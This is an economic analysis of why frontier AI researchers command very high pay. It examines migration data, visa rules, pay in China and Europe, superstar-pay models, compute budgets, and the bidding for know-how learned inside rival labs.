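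Even in Stanford HAI's data, more people still arrive in the United States than leave, but the net flow fell from 324.6 at the 2022 peak to 26.0 in 2025. These figures are twelve-month averages, apparently of monthly moves, so the net gain fell from about 3,900 people a year to about 310. Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, a far broader group than frontier researchers. Annual net migration equalled about 1.8 per cent of that total at the peak and 0.1 per cent in 2025.

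In the simple model with elasticities of 1 and 0.5, such a fall in supply growth would make pay rise about 1.1 percentage points faster each year. That would matter if it lasted for a decade. But the fall came after the rise in pay that the US payroll records show up to 2021, and its effect is much too small to explain packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Researchers who were already in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 NeurIPS authors from 2019 who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With so few people, the true share who stayed could be from about 79 to 92 per cent, which still rules out a mass return. Several of the ten were important, though. Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, returned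 to found Moonshot AI, one of China's leading model developers.

### Visa rules in 2025 and 2026

The US government has recently made it harder to come and to stay. Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026) describes most of the changes, and Stan the proposed fee for skilled-worker visas:

- **From April 2025:** travel bans for some countries, limits on the scheme that lets foreign graduates work after their studies, and checks on applicants' social media.
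- **July 2026:** a final rule that lets students stay for a fixed four years instead of until they finish their course.
- **Proposed in 2026:** a $100,000 fee for work after graduation and a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers.

The four-year limit is awkward for doctoral students in particular, because a computing doctorate usually takes longer than that.

So far, the measured effects are larger for master's students than for doctoral students. A Council of Graduate Schools survey of universities found that applications from foreign students and offers to them fell at both levels for autumn 2026, with bigger falls for master's courses. FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that foreign enrolment in science and engineering fell by 9 per cent between 2024 and 2025, mainly because of a 24 per cent drop in master's students from India.

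Visas are only one cause. In the Council's survey, 83 per cent of universities reported longer visa processing, and 43 per cent said that applicants had declined offers because of funding. The Computing Research Association lists visa problems as one of several likely reasons for the fall in master's enrolment in computer science.

A fall in doctoral admissions takes years to affect the supply of researchers, but fees on work visas could affect it at once. Frontier labs could easily pay these fees. The proposed H-1B fee is about what Anthropic spends on an average employee in a month, at roughly $1.28 million a year. For an employer that pays a salary of $100,000, the fee would double the first-year cost. The fees might therefore push foreign researchers towards the richest companies without greatly reducing how many those companies can hire.

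### The researchers behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became known in early 2025 for models that came close to the best American ones. *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base*, by Zegart and Johnston, traces the careers of the researchers who wrote its papers. Their 2026 update for the Hoover Institution and Stanford covers all 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

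This is good evidence that people trained entirely in China can do frontier work. The evidence is weaker for the people at the centre of the company, because only ten of the 31 researchers who appear on all seven papers belong to this group. The 80 authors who had ever belonged to an American institution were also the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each.

Among authors who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3 per cent ended up in China, which the Hoover Institution treats as a failure by the United States to retain people it trained. But all of these authors had contributed to a Chinese company's papers, so they were much more likely than other migrants to be in China. Sheehan and Zhuang started from people who were in the United States, so their 87 per cent is a better guide to how many stay.

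### What researchers earn in China

China trains far more people in relevant subjects than the United States. In 2020 its universities awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, against 500,000 in the United States. They also award more doctorates in these fields. 凤凰网 cites an estimate from the data company Digital Science of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. The American figure probably misses many people in industry, because they publish much less, but the difference is large.

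Reported AI pay in China rose sharply in 2026. China should have been able to avoid this if high pay came mainly from training too few people. The table combines 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, which carries a report by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, with ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), which summarises a report by Tech Planet.

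| Group | Reported pay | In dollars | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researchers | At least 2 million yuan a year, up from 1 million in 2025 | $280,000 | A researcher at a large company |
| Top new graduates, a few dozen per company | 5 million yuan a year or more | $690,000 | 36Kr; a doctoral candidate described a 6 million yuan package |
| Doctoral interns in core areas | Up to 5,000–6,000 yuan a day | $690–830 a day | 36Kr |
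| Core staff at ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot with three to five years' experience | 10 million yuan a year or more | $1.4 million | **Recruiter** |
| Senior DeepSeek researchers considering a move | 20 million yuan a year or more | $2.8 million | **Recruiter** |

None of these figures is as reliable as American payroll records. The 2 million yuan for an ordinary researcher is what one person says such people now expect, not an average of what they earn. 36Kr's comparison, which implies that interns' pay rose more than tenfold in two years, overstates the increase because it sets the top of today's range of daily rates against an earlier average of 10,000 yuan a month.

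Firmer evidence comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which told all staff by email at the end of 2025 that it would spend 35 per cent more on bonuses and raise the upper limit of pay at every grade. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma, who has no obvious reason to exaggerate, also described pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. Pay has very probably risen a great deal, though the exact amounts are doubtful.

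### Did demand in China grow even faster?

Someone who believes in the shortage could plausibly reply that Chinese demand outgrew even China's large supply. ByteDance had been the most generous employer, but Tencent began to recruit aggressively in the past year. DeepSeek and Moonshot raised large sums from investors, and the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax went public. Carmakers, drug companies and manufacturers have started bidding for researchers too.

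The simple model can roughly estimate how much faster demand must have grown than supply. If ordinary researchers' pay really doubled in a year, it rose by 0.69 log points. With elasticities of 0.5 for demand and 0.1 for supply, as in the earlier one-year example, demand outgrew supply by 0.69 × 0.6 = 0.42 log points, or about 50 per cent. With elasticities of 1 and 0.5, the gap would be 0.69 × 1.5 = 1.04 log points, meaning that demand relative to supply grew to 2.8 times its earlier level.

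The reply can support the idea that supply and demand set pay, but it gives little support to the idea that universities are to blame. Even on the lower estimate, China would have needed 50% more researchers within a year to keep pay from rising, which no university system could have produced. Pay in China might well have risen further if its universities had trained fewer people, but the sudden change in 2026 must have come mostly from demand.

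Another reply is that China also lacks the particular people its companies want. One recruiter told 36Kr that only about 200 people in the country could lead the large-scale training of a new model. A human resources employee at ByteDance said the company's 2024 list of key researchers to pursue had a few hundred names. Both figures are informal, but they are far smaller than the 51,000 active researchers. Companies value these people largely for what they have learned at rivals, and training more PhDs would not directly provide that knowledge.

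Changes in hiring standards support this narrower claim. According to a recruiter quoted by Tech Planet, companies that once made offers to middling candidates now want almost only graduates of top universities who went straight into a leading lab and completed a whole project there. He also says only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to keep training their own large models. A general shortage of trained people should have made employers less selective. The high pay of interns and new graduates is weak evidence of such a shortage, because companies reserve it for a small, carefully chosen group.

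However, China is not a fully independent test, because its companies compete with American ones for some of the same people. Tencent put Yao Shunyu, a well-known researcher from Silicon Valley, in charge of its main models. To attract someone like that, a Chinese company has to offer close to American pay or a much more senior role, no matter how many graduates Chinese universities produce. High pay can therefore spread from one country to the other.

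Migration between the two markets is quite one-sided. In 2025, the United States had 30 Chinese-trained researchers for every American-trained researcher working in China, down from 46 in 2022. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has tried to attract more foreigners with a new visa for scientists and generous research grants. In September 2026, China began barring people who break its export controls from leaving the country. If Chinese researchers find it harder to leave, American offers should have less influence on pay in China.

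### Europe trains researchers and loses many of them

In Carnegie's sample, Europe keeps only 60 per cent of the researchers it trains, compared with 69 per cent in China, 77 per cent in South Korea and 89 per cent in the United States. Europe was already losing people in 2019, when 17 per cent of NeurIPS authors came from there but only 10 per cent worked for European institutions. ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the leading institutions since 2022, though Carnegie finds that Europe has become slightly more attractive as a place to work.

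These losses, like the American gain, built up over many years. In Stanford HAI's data, Germany had a net loss of about 29 people in 2025, out of 48,520 AI authors and inventors. At that rate, migration hardly changes Germany's supply from year to year.

The losses may also look larger than they are. Sheehan and Zhuang classify people by where their employer is headquartered. If Carnegie does the same, a British researcher at Google DeepMind in London counts as a loss to Europe despite never having left. That researcher could still join a European company, but the company would have to compete with Google's pay.

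A shortage of trained researchers is a poor explanation of why they leave Europe. If local employers couldn't find enough researchers and had the money to hire more, we would expect them to raise pay until fewer people left. Pay is unlikely to be the only reason people leave, since better equipment and stronger research groups abroad may also attract them. But as long as four in ten leave, much of the benefit of training more researchers in Europe will go to employers elsewhere, including the American labs that already pay the most.

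## How larger computing budgets raise pay, most of all at the top

When a researcher leaves a European university for a frontier lab, the same idea becomes worth much more because the lab can apply it to far more computing power. Companies' demand for researchers can therefore grow even if researchers are no more able than before and universities train just as many.

Suppose a researcher finds a way to train equally good models with 2 per cent less compute. A company that spends $100 million a year on compute saves $2 million, and one that spends $10 billion saves $200 million. The most that the larger company could sensibly pay the researcher is therefore a hundred times higher, even though the researcher and the supply of researchers are the same.

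The value grows with the budget because a lab can use the same method in all its training runs at almost no extra cost. Some jobs in AI don't become more valuable in this way. A technician can look after only so many servers, so a company with twice as many servers needs about twice as many technicians, and each is worth roughly as much as before.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016. The final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $40 million in hardware and energy. If training costs grow 2.4-fold a year, a method that cuts them by a fixed percentage saves about 80 times as much money after five years.

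However, the $200 million is an upper limit on pay. If the company could instead hire someone whose method saves 1.9 per cent, the better researcher is worth only $10 million more, or 0.1 per cent of the budget. Pay depends mainly on such differences between candidates, and on how much rival employers would gain by hiring them.

### How a small gap in ability becomes a large gap in pay

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few people earn so much in some occupations. Small differences in ability produce large differences in pay when several mediocre performers are a poor replacement for one excellent performer and one person can serve a very large market cheaply, as a singer does with a recording. This is called the star effect.

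For example, suppose three labs each want one lead researcher, and there are three candidates, who could earn $1 million a year elsewhere. The largest lab has twice the computing budget of the middle one, which has twice the budget of the smallest. The table shows the lowest pay at which no lab could gain by outbidding another:

| Researcher | Compute saved | Pay if the largest budget is $100 million | Pay if it is $10 billion | Pay if it is $100 billion |
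|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2.1% | $1.075 million | $8.5 million | $76 million |
| Omar | 2.0% | $1.025 million | $3.5 million | $26 million |
| Ingrid | 1.9% | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

With a largest budget of $10 billion, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Ingrid works for the smallest lab, which has to pay only the $1 million she could earn elsewhere.
2. Omar would save the smallest lab 0.1 per cent of its $2.5 billion budget more than Ingrid does, or $2.5 million. It would pay up to $3.5 million for him, so the middle lab must offer at least that.
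3. Ruth would save the middle lab $5 million more than Omar does. It would pay up to $8.5 million for her, so the largest lab must match that.

Nobody's ability changes across the three cases, but Ruth earns 7.5 per cent more than Ingrid when budgets are small and 76 times as much when they are largest. With a budget of $10 billion, her pay is still only a small part of the $210 million her method saves, because Omar would have saved $200 million.

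Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, solved the same problem for a whole market of chief executives and firms. The most talented executives go to the largest firms, where they add most. Each firm pays just enough more for a slightly better executive to match the extra value that person brings. Adding up these small steps from the bottom of the market to the top gives a formula for pay:

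P = k × R^(β/α) × F^(γ − β/α)

- P is the person's pay.
- F is the size of the person's own firm. Gabaix and Landier measure it by the market value of the firm's shares and debt. For AI researchers, the computing budget is a natural equivalent.
- R is the size of a reference firm, such as the 250th largest, and represents how much rival employers can offer.
- k is larger when talent affects a firm's results more, or differs more between people.
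- α describes how quickly firm size falls with rank. If it is 1, the tenth-largest firm is a tenth as big as the largest.
- β describes how ability is spread at the top. The lower it is, the further the very best people are ahead of the next best.
- γ describes how the benefit of talent grows with firm size. If it is 1, the same person adds the same percentage to the value of a small firm and a large one.

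Gabaix and Landier's estimates are about 1 for α, 2/3 for β and 1 for γ, so pay equals k × R^(2/3) × F^(1/3). If one lab's budget grows eightfold and the others stay the same, pay at that lab doubles. If every budget grows eightfold, pay everywhere grows eightfold, because each lab also has to compete with richer rivals. New employers also raise pay. If they are half as numerous as the existing firms, similar in size, and hire from the same pool of people, pay rises by half.

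In the model, tiny differences in talent lead to large differences in pay. Gabaix and Landier calculate that if the 250th-largest American firm could replace its chief executive with the best one in the country at no extra cost, its value would rise by only 0.016 per cent, or about $4 million for a firm worth $25 billion. Yet the best executive would earn over six times as much as the 250th, roughly $52 million compared with $8 million.

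An extension of the model covers people below the chief executive. Someone whose work has one-eighth the effect of another person's earns half as much, so a researcher responsible for an eighth of a lab's compute would earn about half as much as an equally important person responsible for all of it.

### How well the model fits

The formula fits the pay of American chief executives from 1980 to 2003 well, since their pay and the value of large firms both grew about sixfold. It fits earlier decades badly, because executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970 even though firms grew. Gabaix and Landier suggest several possible reasons, including that more people may have acquired the necessary skills and that firms may have promoted their own staff instead of hiring from rivals. Large budgets alone don't lead to very high pay if firms don't bid for each other's staff.

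The pay of AI researchers fits the star effect. In the payroll records up to 2021, the threshold for the top 10 per cent of pay in industry rose more than average pay did, and the threshold for the top 1 per cent rose much more still.

The theory fits the size of the increases less well. If pay grew in proportion to training costs, it should have risen about 80-fold in the five years to 2021, but the threshold for the top 1 per cent only slightly more than tripled in twenty years. This is probably partly because most of the researchers in the records worked for companies that never trained a very large model. Training costs may also have grown faster than labs' total budgets. Still, the gap is too large to predict pay directly from the growth in compute. Gabaix and Landier also caution that their theory describes typical chief executives better than extreme cases, so it would be risky to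 treat it as a full explanation of one person's package of several hundred million dollars.

### What more graduates would do to top pay

Suppose universities train another thousand researchers, each of whom could save a lab 1 per cent of its compute. In the example where the largest budget is $10 billion, even the smallest lab would lose $22.5 million a year by replacing Ingrid with one of them, so all three researchers keep their jobs. The newcomers might still reduce what Ingrid could earn elsewhere, say from $1 million to $800,000. The three would then each earn $200,000 less, a cut of 20 per cent for Ingrid but only about 2 per cent for Ruth.

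Now suppose that just one of the new graduates is as good as Ruth. The two largest labs hire the two best researchers, Omar moves to the smallest lab, and Ingrid takes a job elsewhere. Ruth's lab now has to pay her only $3.5 million to stop the smallest lab from bidding for her, so her pay can fall by more than half. One person would matter much less in a market with more labs and researchers, but top pay still depends on how many exceptional people universities produce, not on the total number of graduates.

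A larger pool of graduates should contain more exceptional people. If top performers are a fixed share of the population, then in Gabaix and Landier's model doubling the population lowers top pay by 37 per cent. A 20 per cent increase lowers it by 11 per cent, which happens to equal the long-run fall in average pay in the simple supply-and-demand model above. So someone who thinks universities train too few people can reasonably respond to the star effect by arguing that more places could reduce even the highest pay, as long as the extra students are as likely to be exceptional as the existing ones.

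This condition may not hold. Gabaix and Landier tested how chief executives' pay varies with population across 17 countries. Their estimate implies that doubling the population lowers pay by only about 10 per cent, and they could not rule out zero effect, though they describe the international data as poor. A possible explanation is that firms consider only people who have already held senior jobs, and the number of those jobs doesn't grow with the population. Frontier labs restrict their search in a similar way when they want someone who has already run a large training project.

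Nobody knows how good the extra AI students would be. Paying for more places would add some exceptional researchers if departments are turning away applicants almost as good as those they admit, but mostly average ones if departments already admit nearly all the best.

Even in the most favourable case, the number of graduates could hardly grow fast enough to offset the effect of rising budgets on top pay. Under Gabaix and Landier's estimates, a tenfold rise in all budgets raises top pay tenfold, and the pool of candidates would have to become about 32 times larger to cancel that increase.

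### Do labs use compute instead of researchers?

Larger computing budgets might also reduce the need for researchers. A lab with cheap compute could try many ideas at random instead of paying someone to choose the best ones. But more compute also lets a lab run more experiments, which someone has to design and interpret.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which effect is stronger. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. They then estimated the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which labs increase compute per employee. The equation is:

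log(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × log(pay / price of compute)

As compute becomes cheaper, labs spend a larger share of their money on it if σ is above 1, and a larger share on staff if σ is below 1. Economists call compute and researchers substitutes in the first case and complements in the second.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. In one version, research depends on the total amount of compute. In the other, it depends on how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more compute, so a lab can have far more chips than before without being able to run more experiments. The two versions give opposite results:

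| Estimate of σ | Total compute | Experiments near the largest scale |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and computing power are perfect complements, so extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

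Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving similar results, but in the first column, σ fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. That would make compute and researchers weak complements in that version too.

The second column has a deeper problem. The labs don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it is always a third of the compute used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this means that the number of large experiments never changes in their data. Because the second version also controls for training compute, its estimate of σ depends only on changes in staff numbers, which makes it weak evidence that labs can't replace researchers with compute.

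The staff data are also imperfect, because the counts include everyone a lab employs and some pay figures come from job advertisements and websites where employees report their salaries. If labs hired salespeople faster than researchers as they grew, compute per researcher rose more than the study shows, and the estimate of 2.58 is too low.

Later theoretical work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) both treat a strong need for experimental compute as a possibility, but they cite Whitfill and Wu for it, so they aren't independent evidence.

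### What each result would mean for pay

Even if compute and researchers are substitutes in this technical sense, more compute still makes each researcher more productive. In Whitfill and Wu's model, 1 per cent more compute raises the amount that an additional researcher contributes by compute's share of research costs divided by σ. If that share is half and the number of researchers stays the same, then 10 per cent more compute has these effects:

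- With σ at 2.58, an additional researcher contributes about 2 per cent more.
- With σ at 0.89, about 6 per cent more.
- With σ at 0.5, about 10 per cent more.

As long as extra research remains equally valuable, larger budgets therefore still raise pay, and the result affects only how much. Cheap compute could reduce demand for researchers only if labs didn't expand their research enough to make up for it. Between 2014 and 2024 compute became much cheaper, and the labs hired many more people.

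If σ is close to zero, a researcher's value depends on which resource is scarce. A lab with idle chips and too few people to use them would pay a great deal for more researchers. If its staff already have more ideas than the chips can test, another average researcher is worth almost nothing, but someone who can tell which ideas deserve a test could be worth a great deal. This would explain why labs make enormous offers to a few people while showing little interest in many others. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* that Anthropic expressed a similar view in its stock market filing, that concentrated talent matters more than the number of people. But Whitfill and Wu treat all employees as equally good in their model, so their estimates can't confirm this explanation.

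### Spending on staff and on compute

Researchers were a large part of the cost of older models. Cottier and colleagues estimated the total cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, including experiments and failed attempts. With the value of their shares included, research and engineering staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost, computing hardware for 47 to 64 per cent and energy for 2 to 6 per cent.

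These estimates involve a lot of guesswork. Cottier and colleagues had no payroll data for the projects, so they counted the contributors listed on each paper and assumed how much of their time went into the model. They also assumed the same range of pay for all four models, with a middle value of $330,000 a year. Because of that assumption, the similar staff shares for GPT-3 and GPT-4 don't show whether pay per person kept up with spending on compute. They think the 49 per cent staff share for Gemini Ultra is unusually high, partly because Google makes its own chips cheaply, and they warn against applying the shares to later models.

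Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each told investors that they expected to spend more than $100 billion on capital projects that year, much of it on data centres and chips for AI. A package of $400 million over four years costs $100 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of $100 billion. A company could think this worthwhile without believing that the researcher was extraordinarily productive, although much of the equipment serves customers or runs existing products instead of supporting research.

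Anthropic's commitments are also very large. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) put them at roughly $800 billion, based on the October filing. Other journalists reported smaller totals from the same filing, apparently because they counted different types of contract. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gave the figure in its title, and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami's *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026) reported $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. An amendment in November raised the total for all purchases and leases, mostly of computing, to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

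The total covers almost two decades, so the part due soon is a better comparison with staff costs:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Staff costs, third quarter of 2026 at a yearly rate | $6.8 billion |
| Purchases and leases due in the 12 months from October 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Purchases and leases expected by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| All purchases and leases, to 2045 | $900.9 billion |

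Staff costs are about 9 per cent of the first two amounts combined. This is not comparable with the earlier staff share of research costs, which was between 29 and 49 per cent, because much of the compute will answer customers' requests. If only a third of the compute went to research and training, the staff share would be about 22 per cent. That figure is somewhat too high, because Anthropic's staff costs include people who do no research.

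The recorded costs also greatly understate what investors have given up to employees, which complicates the comparison. When Anthropic went public, its employees held share awards worth more than three times the bill for purchases and leases due within a year. Those awards had built up over several years, so their value isn't a yearly cost.

Still, the computing bill makes research that improves efficiency very valuable. One per cent of the $70.7 billion bill is about $700 million, enough to cover the recorded cost of roughly 550 average Anthropic employees for a year. The company could use the spare compute to train better models or serve more customers, though the saving wouldn't immediately reduce the bill, which it has already committed to pay.

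### If the spending is a bubble

Many of these budgets depend on revenue that companies don't yet have. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's large cloud commitments could put heavy pressure on its margins if demand slows, because its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Annualized, that revenue is slightly less than the $70.7 billion due over the following 12 months, so the company needs to keep growing quickly or use its reserves.

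Large budgets can raise pay today even if AI investment is a bubble, because employers base their offers on what they expect a researcher to be worth. A few over-optimistic employers can raise pay across the market. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if one firm in ten wants to pay twice as much as similar firms do, everyone's pay roughly doubles because the other firms must compete, but if one in ten wants to pay only half as much, everyone's pay falls by 9 per cent. Meta's offers in 2025 might therefore have raised pay at other labs even if they were a mistake.

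But a bubble would mean that some of the current pay is temporary. If customers left, labs would have idle chips, and a method that freed another 2 per cent of them would be worth very little. Pay would fall even with the same number of researchers, and share awards would lose value immediately.

### Can employers tell who is worth the money?

Measuring a method's value is often easier than deciding who deserves credit for it. Google DeepMind, for example, found that an algorithm from its AI system AlphaEvolve cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent, a figure Whitfill and Wu cite. But the GPT-4 paper lists 284 contributors, and the Gemini paper lists 941. An outside employer can't easily find out which of them had the decisive ideas, or whether those people would succeed again with different colleagues.

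In principle, this uncertainty should reduce differences in pay. Suppose a lab thinks a candidate is equally likely to save 2.1 or 1.9 per cent of its compute. If the lab cares only about the average result, it should offer that candidate the same pay as someone certain to save 2.0 per cent. Gabaix and Landier similarly point out that the tiny differences in talent they find are the market's estimates, and that the true differences are surely greater.

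In a bidding contest, however, the employer with the highest estimate of the candidate's value tends to win, and that estimate is often too high. Poor measurement can therefore push up the largest offers even as it reduces pay differences elsewhere, so a package of hundreds of millions of dollars doesn't prove that the researcher is worth that much.

### How quickly supply responds

Larger computing budgets can't fully explain high pay, because higher demand raises pay a lot only if the supply of researchers responds slowly. In the model above, with an elasticity of demand of 1, a 30 per cent rise in demand raises pay by 20 per cent if the elasticity of supply is 0.5, but by only 5 per cent if that elasticity is 5.

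The supply of people with relevant experience did respond somewhat. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 lists 25 contributors, and by GPT-4 the number had grown more than elevenfold. Over the same period, the cost of the hardware used to develop the models grew from $4 million to $90 million, or more than 22-fold. Some of the additional contributors may have had small roles, so the number who could lead such a project probably grew less. Very few universities can afford training runs on this scale, so most people can learn to manage one only by working for a company that already carries them out.

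## Know-how learned inside companies, and the bidding for it

Researchers at Chinese AI companies call what they learn from training a large model a "recipe". According to 华尔街见闻, a recipe covers how big to make the model, which data to use and in what proportions, how to train it, and which tricks make a difference. Universities can't easily teach this, because hardly anyone there has done it at full scale.

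A model's abilities depend heavily on its data mixture, the proportions of web pages, books, code and other text it learns from. Nobody can afford to try every mixture on a full-size model, so labs test many of them on small models and predict which will work best on a large one. Some predictions turn out wrong, and people who have seen that happen are better at judging the next ones.

Knowing which experiments failed is also useful, and researchers seldom publish their failures. Suppose a lab has 20 promising ideas, of which two work, and each costs $1 million to test. A researcher who saw all 20 results at another company could save the lab $18 million and perhaps several months. The savings can be much larger, since one complete experiment on a large model can cost 100 million yuan ($14 million) or more, according to 华尔街见闻.

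Large training runs also break down. When Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours, according to the company's 2024 paper on the model. Meta's engineers had written software that handled nearly all of these stoppages. Knowing what to do is harder when the machines work but the model suddenly starts learning badly. Someone has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved version, skip some of the data or slow the learning down, and a wrong decision can waste weeks of computing.

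Some of this know-how is public, as Meta's paper shows. But frontier companies now publish less of their research, Bratton reports in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers to Not Work*. The less they publish, the more their rivals have to rely on hiring people who worked there.

### How many people could lead a large run?

Estimates of how many people can do this work are usually small, and most come from people with a stake in the answer. The figure of 200 people in China who could lead large-scale training came from a recruiter, who earns money by finding them. Naveen Rao, then head of AI at the software company Databricks, told The Verge (2024) that finding top researchers was like looking for LeBron James. Rao had sold his own AI start-up to Databricks the year before for $1.3 billion. The investor David Cahn has based his reasoning on 50 people who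 might be able to achieve human-level AI, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's David Cahn on the AI talent arms race* (2025), though he admits that the value of any one researcher is unknown. TechSpot estimates that about 2,000 people worldwide can build the large general models behind products like ChatGPT, but gives no source.

None of these people explains how they counted. They may also be confusing people who have led a large run with people who could lead one. If only 30 such runs have taken place, only about 30 people can have been in overall charge of one, even if 3,000 could have done it well.

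Very few companies have offered the chance to learn this know-how. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* says high costs had reduced the leading developers to five: OpenAI with Microsoft, Anthropic with Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI. The list omits the Chinese companies, but the number is small even with them.

More people should gain experience leading large training runs as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Extrapolating the trend gave about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If five new people learned to lead a run from each one, about 150 people would know how by the start of 2027 and more than 1,000 by 2030, even if the number of doctorates didn't change. The true numbers would be lower, because the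 same people often lead several runs. The largest runs will also be much bigger by 2030, so some of the experience may be out of date.

The evidence is mixed on how much this experience matters. ByteDance first put an experienced engineer from its search, advertising and recommendation business in charge of its AI models, then replaced him with Wu Yonghui, who had worked on Gemini at Google. 华尔街见闻 treats this as proof that a leader must have trained such models before. DeepSeek's success suggests that experience matters less. More than half of its authors with known careers had only worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and few of those people could have worked on a frontier model before. So able people can learn the work fairly quickly if a company gives them enough computing power, though fewer companies may be willing to do that than it seems.

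### Why companies don't try out more newcomers

The economist Marko Terviö argued in *Superstars and Mediocrities* (2009) that some industries discover too little talent because the company that pays to test a newcomer can't keep the benefit, since rivals bid up the person's pay once they prove able.

Suppose a lab lets an untested researcher lead a training run. Mistakes will cost it an average of $10 million, and one newcomer in ten turns out to be excellent. An excellent leader is worth $30 million a year more than the person the lab would otherwise have used, for five years. Ten trials therefore cost $100 million and produce one leader worth $150 million, so they are worthwhile for the industry as a whole. Whether they are worthwhile for the lab depends on what rivals offer the successful one:

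| Best outside offer, above ordinary pay | What the lab keeps over five years | Lab's result from ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | Gain of $50 million |
| $10 million a year | $100 million | Breaks even |
| $20 million a year | $50 million | Loss of $50 million |
| $30 million a year | Nothing | Loss of $100 million |

If several labs can see who succeeded, they should bid close to $30 million a year, and no lab will want to pay for the trials.

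Newcomers could solve the problem by paying for their own trials, since a one-in-ten chance of $150 million is worth more than $10 million, but almost nobody has $10 million to risk. They could also promise to stay for five years at ordinary pay, but courts don't force people to keep working for an employer. Companies therefore tend to try newcomers only when the trial pays for itself immediately. As a result, in Terviö's model, mediocre veterans keep their jobs and the few people of proven ability earn far more than they would if companies tested more newcomers.

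In this model, plenty of untested people are always willing to work for ordinary pay. Training more of them makes the queue longer but doesn't lead to more trials, so the pay of proven people stays the same. This is perhaps the best explanation of how top pay could be very high without a shortage of graduates.

The number of researchers at Anthropic grew by about 150 per cent in a year, but the research team had an average of 12 to 16 years' professional experience, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. These figures, from the data company People in AI, fit a company that prefers people who have already proved themselves, though they are based on LinkedIn profiles and include experience outside AI.

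Other facts fit this explanation less well. Newcomers can show some of their ability in small experiments, which cost much less than $10 million. Rivals can't always tell who deserves credit for a model with hundreds of contributors, which lets the employer keep more of the benefit. Labs can also make leaving expensive by granting shares that vest over several years, although a rich rival can compensate recruits for the shares they give up. Underinvestment in newcomers is therefore likely to be worst for the most senior roles, where a trial is expensive and success is easy to see.

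### What a company gets by hiring from a rival

A company that hires a rival's researcher gets skill it could also get from an equally good graduate, but it may be paying for other things that no graduate could provide.

A company can learn a rival's methods by hiring its researchers. In 2024 ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had led the training of models for images and text at Alibaba, for more than 10 million yuan a year. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) credits him with ByteDance's rapid progress in this area, which led to its successful video model Seedance. ByteDance also had plenty of computing power and staff, so it is hard to know how much of the progress was due to him. Knowledge of a rival's methods loses value as it spreads, because a second hire who brings the same knowledge adds little. A company may not even need to hire anyone to get it, since some candidates describe their team's methods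 in interviews.

When a company hires a whole team that already works well together, it doesn't have to guess which members made the team successful, and the members can start work without getting to know each other first.

After OpenAI lost several researchers to Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that it felt as if "someone has broken into our home and stolen something", TechSpot reports. OpenAI responded by revising its pay, so the bidding also benefited people who stayed.

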